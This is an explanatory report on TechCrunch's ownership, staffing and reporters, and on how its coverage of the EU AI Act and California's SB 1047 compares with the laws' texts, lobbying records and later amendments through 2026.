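# TechCrunch's coverage of AI regulation, from the EU AI Act to California's SB 1047

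## What is TechCrunch, and who reported on AI policy for it?

TechCrunch is an American news site, based in San Francisco, that covers technology companies, especially startups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare launched it in June 2005 through their firm Archimedes Ventures. When governments began to write legislation on artificial intelligence, the site's reporters covered that too, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can be used for many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots). SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

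TechCrunch's own articles were not available for this account, so it relies on other publications that quote or describe them. It attributes a view or a choice of emphasis to TechCrunch only where an outside source does.

### Owners and income

The internet company AOL bought TechCrunch from its founders in 2010 for about $25 million. Verizon, the telephone company, bought AOL in 2015. In 2021 it sold its media businesses, including TechCrunch and Yahoo, to the private equity firm Apollo Global Management for $5 billion. Apollo named the group Yahoo Inc., which sold TechCrunch to Regent LP, another private equity firm, in March 2025.

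TechCrunch is free to read. Waugh (2025), in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*, lists its sources of income as advertising, sponsorship and events. The main event is Disrupt, an annual conference where founders pitch to judges, investors look for companies, and well-known guests speak. In the conference's competition, Startup Battlefield, 20 young companies compete before judges for $100,000. Past entrants include the file-storage company Dropbox. From 2007 to 2015, TechCrunch also ran Crunchbase, a directory of startups and their funding rounds.

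TechCrunch's advertisers and sponsors want to reach founders and investors, who also attend its Disrupt conference. Some of them run or fund companies that an AI law would regulate, or fear that it would. A TechCrunch reporter writing about SB 1047 therefore had readers, and possibly conference guests, who wanted the bill to fail. That is a reason to check the coverage for a bias towards industry, but it isn't evidence of one. The site also has a reason to be accurate, because founders who may soon have to comply with a law need to know what is in it.

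People close to the site have described its relation to startups differently. Jazz Gandhi, a technology publicist whom Waugh quotes, said that European startups needed "the support from this publication". Romain Dillet, who reported for TechCrunch from Paris for 13 years, called the staff "tech enthusiasts who happen to be reporters" and said they had avoided both cynicism and cheerleading. Neither was talking about AI law, and I would not rely heavily on either account, because Gandhi's job is to get coverage for clients and Dillet was defending his own work as he left.

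The documented conflict of interest in TechCrunch's history dates from 2011, when critics objected that Arrington had invested in companies the site covered. The dispute ended with his departure. The writers Paul Carr and Sarah Lacy also left, and Lacy started another technology site, PandoDaily, in January 2012. Ingrid Lunden, who joined TechCrunch the following month and later ran its international coverage, remembered "a tiny team limping after a founder coup", with many people already predicting the site's end. The complaint concerned one man's investments, and the site has been sold three times since. No similar complaint about its AI coverage has come to light, and the 2011 dispute is no reason to assume one.

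### The reporters

Natasha Lomas, a senior reporter, covered technology policy in Europe, including the EU AI Act. In her parting statement, which Waugh prints, she said she had covered startups and tech policy for more than a decade. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it came into force in August 2024, so she was on the staff throughout its passage. She had earlier reported for silicon.com, a business technology site. The Org's *Natasha Lomas*, a directory profile, lists her interests as tech policy, privacy and data protection, and the accountability of AI and algorithms.

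Her statement also gives some idea of how she saw the job, though she was describing herself while looking for her next employer. She called her work "public interest reporting", listed fundamental rights among her subjects alongside AI, health technology and climate, and wrote that the effects of digital technology are still "unevenly and even sharply felt". This differs from the startup enthusiasm in Dillet's description, which suggests that the site's business model is not a reliable guide to a reporter's outlook.

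Lomas left in spring 2025 and became technology editor at Euractiv, a media network in Brussels. She manages a team of tech policy reporters there, according to Resilience Media, a defence technology publication that lists her as an editor-at-large. She also freelances and has written for the Guardian and the BBC.

The best independent record of who covered AI for TechCrunch in the United States is a series of short staff notices on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism that Chris Roush founded. The notices give beats and dates but seldom mention particular articles, so they can show who covered AI at a given time, but not who wrote what about a given bill.

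Kyle Wiggers joined TechCrunch as a senior reporter in March 2022 and became its artificial intelligence editor three years later (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). He held the post for about three months before leaving in June 2025 for a job in communications (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*).

Maxwell Zeff joined TechCrunch in July 2024 to cover consumer news and artificial intelligence, as Roush (2024) reported in *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*, weeks before California's legislature passed SB 1047. He was still there in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower California law that centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. He left at the end of October for the magazine Wired. Roush (2025) reprinted Wired's memo announcing the hire in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*. The memo credits Zeff with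 covering AI policy at Gizmodo, the technology site where he worked before TechCrunch, and praises his TechCrunch scoops on startups and their leaders. This suggests that regulation was one part of a wide beat at TechCrunch, though Wired was hiring him to write about the business of AI, so its editor had reason to stress that side of his work.

Rebecca Bellan had been at TechCrunch since 2021, first covering transportation, and moved to AI in June 2025, nine months after the fight over SB 1047 ended. Roush (2025), in *TechCrunch's Bellan moves to AI beat*, quotes her at the time of the move as interested in how people use AI, "how it's being regulated, and where the hype cracks". A speaker biography for an April 2026 conference, HumanX's *THE AI STAGE TAKES EUROPE*, also lists policy as part of her work, along with business and emerging trends.

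TechCrunch gave Wiggers's old title to Russell Brandom, whom it hired from Rest of World, a publication on technology outside the West. Before that, Brandom spent ten years at The Verge, where his last role was in policy, according to Talking Biz News' *TechCrunch seeks a senior reporter in San Francisco*, a page that collects several of these notices.

None of the notices mentions anyone in the United States whose whole job was policy. That fits the direction Connie Loizos set when she became editor in chief, while Yahoo still owned the site. Talking Biz News quoted her as saying that TechCrunch would "lean even more heavily" into startups and venture capital and spend more of its time on original stories. An AI bill could fit either priority, as news that affects startups or as a scoop. The notices don't make clear how often an editor chose to treat one as a subject in its own right.

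Lomas, Wiggers and Zeff had all left TechCrunch by November 2025. Its 2026 reporting is therefore largely by different people from those who covered the AI Act and SB 1047, so a change in tone between the two periods need not mean a change in editorial policy.

### The cuts in Europe

Lomas was one of a group. On 1 June 2025 Sifted, a European publication on startups, reported that TechCrunch had closed its operations on the continent, a story that Roush (2025), in *TechCrunch shuts European operations*, relayed the next day. A week later Waugh put the losses at around ten staff. The company had not confirmed a number. Those who left included:

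- Mike Butcher, editor-at-large, who began as the site's only employee in Europe and stayed for 18 years;
- Lunden, who had written more than 6,500 stories;
- Dillet, who had written about 3,500;
- Paul Sawers, a senior writer in London who covered business software, AI and open source;
- Carly Page, whose work on cybersecurity took in government policy.

At the time of the sale, Loizos wrote that its structure would ensure "minimal disruption", but departures began within weeks. It is less clear than most of the coverage suggests who decided on the cuts. Dillet blamed Regent, which he said "thought international startup coverage wasn't essential". Butcher was more careful in a statement reprinted by the startup news site Silicon Canals. He said that Regent had acquired TechCrunch and its American staff from Yahoo, that he and his European colleagues lost their jobs during this process, and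 that he spoke for neither company.

TechCrunch's audience had been shrinking before any of this. Waugh cites estimates from the analytics firm Semrush of 12.12 million visitors in September 2024 and 9.4 million in April 2025, a fall of about 22%. Lunden's last day was 30 April, so the loss of the European team cannot explain the drop. A second firm, Similarweb, counted 10.5 million visits in May, 58% of them from the United States and 5% from Britain. Because Similarweb's total counts visits rather than visitors, it can't be combined with Semrush's figures to show a trend. It does show that most of the audience was in the United States, which would matter to an owner looking for savings. Technology publications in general were also short of money. The founder of Silicon Canals wrote in the same article that advertising, content marketing, job adverts and events no longer gave them a predictable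 income.

Regent's chairman, Michael Reinstein, responded in a TechCrunch article on 11 June, under the title of chairman and publisher. Tobitt (2025), in *Techcrunch owner says he is 'doubling down' on Europe after staff axed*, quotes him as calling the reports of a withdrawal "flat-out wrong". He pointed to Foundry, the publisher of PCWorld, Macworld and other technology titles, which Regent had bought a week before TechCrunch. Foundry already had journalists across Europe, and Regent planned to combine the strengths of the two companies. Roush (2025), in *TechCrunch says it's not backing out of Europe*, published a longer extract in which Reinstein also called it "patently false" that the new owners thought international coverage inessential.

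Former staff were scornful. Catherine Shu, a senior reporter until 2024, said she was shocked by the "cruelty" of such a post weeks after the layoffs. Robin Wauters, who left in 2012 and later co-founded the news site Tech.eu, said TechCrunch was "very much retreating". John Biggs, editor-at-large until 2018, told Europeans to stop giving it interviews and accused Reinstein of dismissing the best startup reporters to get cheaper ones. Dan Taylor, a former managing editor of Tech.eu, thought the post had turned a business decision into "a reputation disaster".

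Most of these critics had old loyalties to the people who lost their jobs, or had worked for a competitor. The objection from Andrii Degeler, another technology journalist, does not depend on such ties. He pointed out that each of Foundry's titles has a narrow purpose, such as covering consumer gadgets or corporate IT, and said that none appeared to have a fraction of the expertise in European technology that TechCrunch had just lost. His point applies fairly strongly to AI law, since a laptop reviewer in Munich does not replace a reporter who followed one regulation for years. The timing was also poor, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025.

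In the following months, TechCrunch advertised for a senior reporter, and then for a senior reporter on AI, and required both to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Talking Biz News' *Editor Ayer among the TechCrunch layoffs*, another page of collected notices, includes both adverts. They suggest that TechCrunch did not go on to hire in Europe, which could still have fulfilled Reinstein's promise. No notice mentions a successor to Lomas.

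### Changes in 2026

Regent still owned TechCrunch in December 2026, but the staff had continued to shrink. Becca Szkutak, a reporter, left in April to write for an automation trade association (Roush, 2026, *Szkutak departs TechCrunch for new job*). Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, who covered hacking, surveillance and privacy, left later in the year, and The Wall Street Journal hired Sean O'Kane, a senior transportation reporter.

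Layoffs followed in the first days of December. Those laid off included Dominic-Madori Davis, who covered startups and venture capital (Roush, 2026, *Davis among the TechCrunch layoffs*); Marina Temkin, who also covered venture capital (Roush, 2026, *Reporter Temkin among the TechCrunch layoffs*); Theresa Loconsolo, who had produced more than 400 episodes of the podcast Equity (Roush, 2026, *Producer Loconsolo among TechCrunch layoffs*); and the editor Ram Ayer. No total number of layoffs has been published. Davis and Temkin had both worked on the subject that Loizos had promised to emphasize. None of the four had AI policy as a beat, and the notices do not mention Bellan or Brandom.

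## How did TechCrunch report on the EU AI Act?

Natasha Lomas reported on the EU AI Act for TechCrunch, but only one outside work that cites her on the Act has been found. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites two of her articles from 2024. It uses one for the law's timetable and quotes three words from the other on how long the law took to pass. Two citations are too few to support a conclusion about her coverage as a whole, but they do allow a check of some dates.

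### How the Act works

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe its core as product safety law. Companies largely judge for themselves whether their systems comply, and the authorities get involved mainly when something goes wrong. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, sets out four levels of risk:

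- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these uses outright. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality.
- High risk: companies may sell these systems if they meet detailed requirements. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example. Its developer has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight, and must assess whether the system complies before selling it.
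- Limited risk: the main duty is openness. The developer of a chatbot, for instance, has to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk: most AI falls here, and the Act adds no duties.

The first draft gave almost no rights to people affected by these systems' decisions. Europe's data protection regulators objected, and Kaminski and Selbst attribute two later additions to the regulators' criticism. The first lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The second requires public bodies, lenders and some insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the result as a hybrid, still mostly about product safety but with some protection of rights. Neither of the two citations of Lomas concerns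 these protections.

### The rules for general-purpose models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The EU AI Act sorts AI by its use, so it had no obvious place for a model that can write a poem, a legal brief or a computer program. Lawmakers kept that structure and added separate rules for general-purpose models.

Kaminski and Selbst attribute this to alarm over ChatGPT, which is a little too simple. A press release they cite shows that the Council, which represents national governments, had general-purpose provisions in its version by 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT launched and too soon for it to have been the reason. ChatGPT did make the issue more pressing, though, and Gstrein and colleagues identify the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 as the first to take full account of it.

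Under the final rules, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but not the copyright ones. Stricter rules cover models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). About 20 models had crossed that threshold by 2025. Their developers must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, while national authorities oversee most high-risk systems.

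The main argument against the rules was that models were the wrong thing to regulate. Arthur Mensch of the French startup Mistral AI compared a model to the programming language C, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Mensch argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware, not the language.

Parliament answered that early testing could catch faults such as biased language or poor security, however the model was later used. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't check much about that model unless the developer hands over information, which also supports Parliament's position. The comparison with C also works badly for the most serious risks. The European Commission gives the example of a model that enables a chemical or biological attack, where much of the danger would lie in the model itself,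 before anyone had built a product on it.

### Lobbying

Most of the detailed evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Companies were lobbying well before the final talks. In early 2023, the group's report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* credited them with narrowing the definition of AI and getting Parliament and the Council to put off the question of general-purpose models.

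The large American companies then found allies among European startups. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), O played a key part in turning the French government against rules for these models. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, arguing that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

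The founder of the startup Aleph Alpha met the whole German government at a cabinet retreat that August. French, German and Italian officials held a summit with industry in October. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) judged the three governments' joint resistance "largely successful".

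The group also found that in 2023, 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the Act were with corporate interests, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Meta sent EU governments 134 pages of proposed changes, according to a document that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom of information request. These figures are good evidence of corporate access, but they don't show that the meetings changed the text. Companies that a law will regulate also have an obvious reason to ask for more meetings.

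Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, makes the stronger claim that lobbying by technology companies and member states watered down much of the Act. She blames lobbying for the reliance on self-certification, the weak oversight and the wide exceptions. Governments did resist Parliament's version, which supports part of her claim. But self-assessment was already part of the product safety approach that the Commission chose in 2021, so lobbying over the later drafts can't fully explain the Act's reliance on it. Binding duties for general-purpose models also survived despite the campaign against them.

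The argument continued after the law passed. The Commission had arranged for a Code of Practice explaining in detail how developers of general-purpose models can comply. In March 2025, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared that pressure from American companies and the Trump administration would dilute these rules. A month later, Kroet (2025) covered a similar accusation from Corporate Europe Observatory in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, and a letter from the US mission to the EU opposing the code. The Commission approved the code on 1 August 2025, the day before the developers' duties began to apply.

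This was an awkward story for a site that mainly covers startups. Two of Europe's best-known AI startups were on the same side as Meta, so a reporter could have written about young companies resisting a burden or about large companies gaining useful allies. Yew and colleagues do not cite Lomas on lobbying, so their paper does not show which approach she chose.

### Adoption, and who reported the talks

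Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. According to Wachter, the bans and the general-purpose rules nearly prevented it. Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted to finish before Belgium took over in January, partly because it feared Belgium would shelve the law. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council did so on 21 May.

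Wachter cites Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv on the negotiations, as do Gstrein and colleagues. Euractiv is the Brussels network that Lomas joined after leaving TechCrunch. Bertuzzi had followed the talks closely and sometimes reported on the latest compromise proposals. The academics needed a source for closed meetings and used a specialist outlet, a choice that may have had little to do with the quality of Lomas's or anyone else's reporting.

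### The two articles by Lomas

Lomas published the first article on 12 July 2024, under the headline "EU's AI Act gets published in bloc's Official Journal, starting clock on legal deadlines". The EU publishes its laws in the Official Journal. Yew and colleagues cite the article in their background section, where they write that the Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and would be in full effect by 2027.

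The official record supports all of this. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 12 July 2024 as the publication date, so Lomas reported it the same day. Under Article 113, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 August.

The 2027 date that Yew and colleagues took from a news story was more accurate than the one Gstrein and colleagues gave in a specialist journal. Gstrein and colleagues wrote that the Act would apply in full from 2 August 2026, which Article 113 set as the general date of application. But the same article allowed a further year, until 2 August 2027, for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

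The comparison shows only that Lomas was a reliable source for a timetable, which is a modest test for a reporter with her experience. The dates were in a public document that she had reason to consult, and the sentence is Yew and colleagues' own summary, which cites Lomas but doesn't quote her.

The second article, from 16 November 2024, was a general guide called "EU AI Act: Everything you need to know". Yew and colleagues use its phrase "lengthy legislative process" when arguing that the Act's two aims, encouraging innovation and protecting people, came through the negotiations largely intact. The description is fair, as more than three years passed between the Act's proposal and publication. It doesn't attribute the delay to lobbyists, governments or Parliament.

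Yew and colleagues don't mention anyone Lomas quoted in either article. They write about how companies might obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. A company could, for example, place a person outside the EU between a model and its European customers, then argue that nobody in the EU was using the model's output. Yew and colleagues rely on the law itself and legal scholars for arguments of this kind. They use Lomas only for background, so their paper is a poor guide to any analysis or investigation she may have published.

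Her interviews with lawmakers and her coverage of data protection authorities therefore remain an open question. Those authorities enforce privacy law, so they did not have to wait for the AI Act. Italy's regulator had a dispute with OpenAI in 2023, and ChatGPT returned to Italian users that April after the company responded to the regulator. Gstrein and colleagues cite a Reuters report on that episode.

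### Enforcement and delays in late 2026

The year 2027 is now out of date because Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament dates the law's adoption to 29 May, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts Parliament's approval in June. Lomas had left TechCrunch about a year before either date, so any reporting the site did on the amendment is by other writers.

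| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
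| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Enforcement is therefore only partly under way. Authorities can enforce the bans with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global revenue. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, a year after their duties began. The high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act's substance, do not yet apply.

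Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, which matters a great deal when the legal requirements are as general as "human oversight". The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to the Code of Practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance.

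Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the amendment "more cosmetic than real" and argued that it only gave Brussels more time. Wachter, who wanted more bans and outside audits, had almost the opposite complaint. The postponement does little to address either complaint, since companies will still face most of the same high-risk requirements, only later.

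## How did TechCrunch report on SB 1047 and other American rules?

Other publications quoted TechCrunch more on SB 1047 than on the EU AI Act, mainly for its interviews with the senator who wrote the bill and a startup founder who opposed it. Much of what the two men said concerns the bill's contents, so readers can check their arguments against its text.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and cost more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of those models if further training cost more than $10 million. Developers outside California would have had to comply if they did business there.

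Developers' main duty was to write and follow a safety and security protocol. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary, explains that the protocol had to cover model theft, testing and dangerous capabilities, but developers could decide the details. They also had to publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down any copy of the model they controlled. Before releasing a model, they had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. If they found an unreasonable risk, they could not release it, according to a legal summary by Inside Global Tech.

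The bill counted four things as critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from crimes that a model commits largely on its own;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers.

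### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024 after months of complaints from industry. The most important change was that the state attorney general could no longer sue a developer for careless safety practices unless a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The AI company Anthropic had asked for this change.

Wiener also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and kept only a nine-member board within an existing agency. Developers who lied in their safety documents would face civil penalties instead of prosecution for perjury. The standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a much older legal term that courts know how to apply.

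Maxwell Zeff covered the amendments for TechCrunch the same day, under the headline "California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote, taking advice from Anthropic". "Weakens" is a sound judgement. Brookings also concluded that the limit on lawsuits "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill, and confirmed Anthropic's part in the change.

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate agreed the next day, by 30 to 9.

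### What others quoted from TechCrunch

In August 2024 the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a magazine about the press, used TechCrunch's reporting three times in an article on SB 1047. It first borrowed TechCrunch's description of the bill's aim, which was to stop people from using large models to cause critical harms, such as a bioweapon attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack. This description conveys the scale of harm better than CJR's own summary, which omits the threshold for crimes by AI models and so makes it look as if a single injury could count. The description is accurate but incomplete, because both examples involve a human attacker and the bill also covered models acting largely on their own. TechCrunch may have explained this elsewhere in its article, since CJR relayed only one sentence.

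CJR then quoted Wiener, who told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and that the new version had "addressed the core concerns". CJR contrasted this with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who called the changes "window dressing". Wiener had a point about perjury and the new regulator, two of the loudest complaints. But Casado was right that the basic objection remained, because a developer could still be liable for what someone else did with its model.

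Jeremy Nixon, chief executive of the AI startup Omniscience, objected to SB 1047. He told TechCrunch that the law should punish bad actors who cause critical harm, not the labs that openly develop and distribute the technology. He also saw "a deep confusion at the center of the bill" in the idea that language models could differ in how hazardous their capabilities were. He thought all models probably had hazardous capabilities as the bill defined them.

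The term "hazardous capability" came from the bill's April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That draft offered an exemption to developers who could reasonably rule out that a model had such a capability or might come close to having one. If every model had one, as Nixon believed, nobody could have used the exemption, which lawmakers later removed.

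The test in the final text, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, is whether there is an unreasonable risk that a model will "cause or materially enable a critical harm", which is a question of degree. A model might repeat some dangerous facts from a chemistry textbook without materially helping anyone to build a weapon. Nixon's objection therefore has little force against the final bill, and CJR quoted it without mentioning the change in wording. His premise is also hard to accept, since a model that can break into computer systems is more dangerous than one that can't. He would have had a better case against the word "unreasonable", which the bill did not define, so a developer might have learned only in court that it had misjudged the risk.

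Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes Wiener as telling TechCrunch that society has a habit of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", and that lawmakers should act first. The bill's requirements to test models and plan for emergencies fit that argument, but its amended rules on lawsuits fit it less well, because the state would usually have had to wait for a disaster, or the threat of one, before suing.

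Engadget used the quotation in its report on Newsom's veto, but Wiener was arguing for the bill, not responding to the governor. No outside source found so far quotes TechCrunch's own report on the veto.

### Four claims a reporter had to check

Opponents of SB 1047 made several claims that the bill's text did not support. Brookings examined four of them, which are useful for testing any article about the bill.

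One criticism of SB 1047 was that developers would have to prove that no possible use of their model could lead to catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called this virtually impossible, and it would have been, but the version they were criticizing required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, promoted another claim, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The jail provision covered perjury, which in California means deliberately stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified. A more reasonable concern was that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, which the August amendments removed.

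The shutdown requirement was less clear. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said it would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded. An amendment in June had limited the requirement to versions "controlled by a developer", but another part of the same text still referred to covered models without that limit. Brookings accepts that this could have confused people. The final amendments fixed the wording, so whether a report on Li's claim was fair depends partly on when it appeared.

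The most common claim was that the bill would regulate startups and academics. Few of them could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would rarely have applied to them directly. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless told poll respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favour of the bill and 46% against. The Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, asked instead about safety tests to prevent disasters such as biological attacks and found 77% support, so neither result means much without the wording of the question.

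None of the outside quotations shows whether TechCrunch repeated or corrected these four claims. Nixon's remark about hazardous capabilities is the closest, but it isn't one of the four.

### The lobbying and the two sides' best arguments

Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against the bill, OpenAI also opposed it, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator saying the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* notes that the big companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters of the bill.

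Three more TechCrunch headlines concern this dispute:

- "OpenAI's opposition to California's AI bill 'makes no sense,' says state senator" (Zeff, 21 August);
- "'Disappointed but not surprised': Former employees speak on OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047" (Zeff, 23 August);
- "Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill" (Devin Coldewey, 26 August).

The headlines show that TechCrunch reported on OpenAI's position and on criticism of it. They are not a representative sample of the site's coverage, since they are just those that later accounts of the bill happened to cite.

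Some of the opposition came from politicians who wanted AI regulation. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. They argued in a letter that it was unreasonable to ask developers to "completely control" how people use their products, and that developers could hardly certify certain outcomes without undermining users' rights, including privacy. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

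The bill required reasonable care, so "completely control" is an exaggeration. But the letter's concern was strongest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well have decided that releasing a dangerous model under those conditions was careless. Meta argued that developers would therefore release fewer open models. Many startups build on these models, so the bill could have hurt them even though it didn't regulate them.

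Supporters replied that ordinary liability law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. If so, the bill would mostly have clarified an existing duty and added less risk for open models than Meta suggested. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that sponsored the bill, told The Markup that technology companies objected because they weren't used to the liability that makers of other products face. Wiener pointed out that the companies' safety promises were voluntary, and that nobody knew who would be running the companies in five years or what pressure they would be under to make money.

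This is a good answer for models that developers keep on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and cut off access. It is less convincing for open models, because developers can do very little after releasing them. Supporters could fairly say that this is a reason not to release a model that might help someone kill thousands of people. But withholding such models would still hurt startups and researchers, even with the exemption for small developers.

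### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported it, reprinted the governor's message with critical comments in his newsletter, thezvi. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on how people used a model, so strict ones would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on better evidence about where AI was heading.

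Newsom did not dispute Wiener's argument for acting early. He wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", which is close to what Wiener had told TechCrunch.

The objection about size is the least persuasive. Senator Scott Wiener had set a high threshold to spare small companies, and Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on them. As Mowshowitz wrote, it made little sense for Newsom to then fault the bill for leaving them out. The governor could also have signed it and asked for rules on smaller models later. In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these points while there was time to change the text.

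Regulating uses is a more serious alternative, and the EU AI Act does much of that. But rules about use offer little protection against a model that is dangerous in itself, because a person planning an attack will ignore them. Mensch's comparison of models to the programming language C has the same weakness.

Newsom may also have had economic reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes him telling a technology conference that he wanted "to maintain our dominance", but also felt a responsibility to address extreme risks. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that officials who couldn't predict the bill's effects might have seen a veto as the safer choice. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom chose Li to lead work on new safeguards. She had vocally opposed the bill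 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million. Her expertise was a good reason to choose her, but the choice did little to convince the bill's supporters that industry hadn't influenced the decision.

### Executive orders and the state laws that followed

Wiener had argued that California could not wait for the federal government to act. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that gave federal agencies instructions on AI safety and security. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

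In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump told the attorney general to challenge those that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatened to withhold some federal grants, including money for broadband. The order did not itself override any state law. Trump's administration asked Congress to preempt state laws, but Congress had not agreed on a bill. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, found no sign by mid-June 2026 that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld funding. States had introduced more AI bills that year than the year before.

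Another order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release.

California had meanwhile passed SB 53, which Wiener expanded in July 2025 using recommendations from the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents within 15 days, but it does not include SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement or ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Late amendments narrowed it further, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology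 industry.

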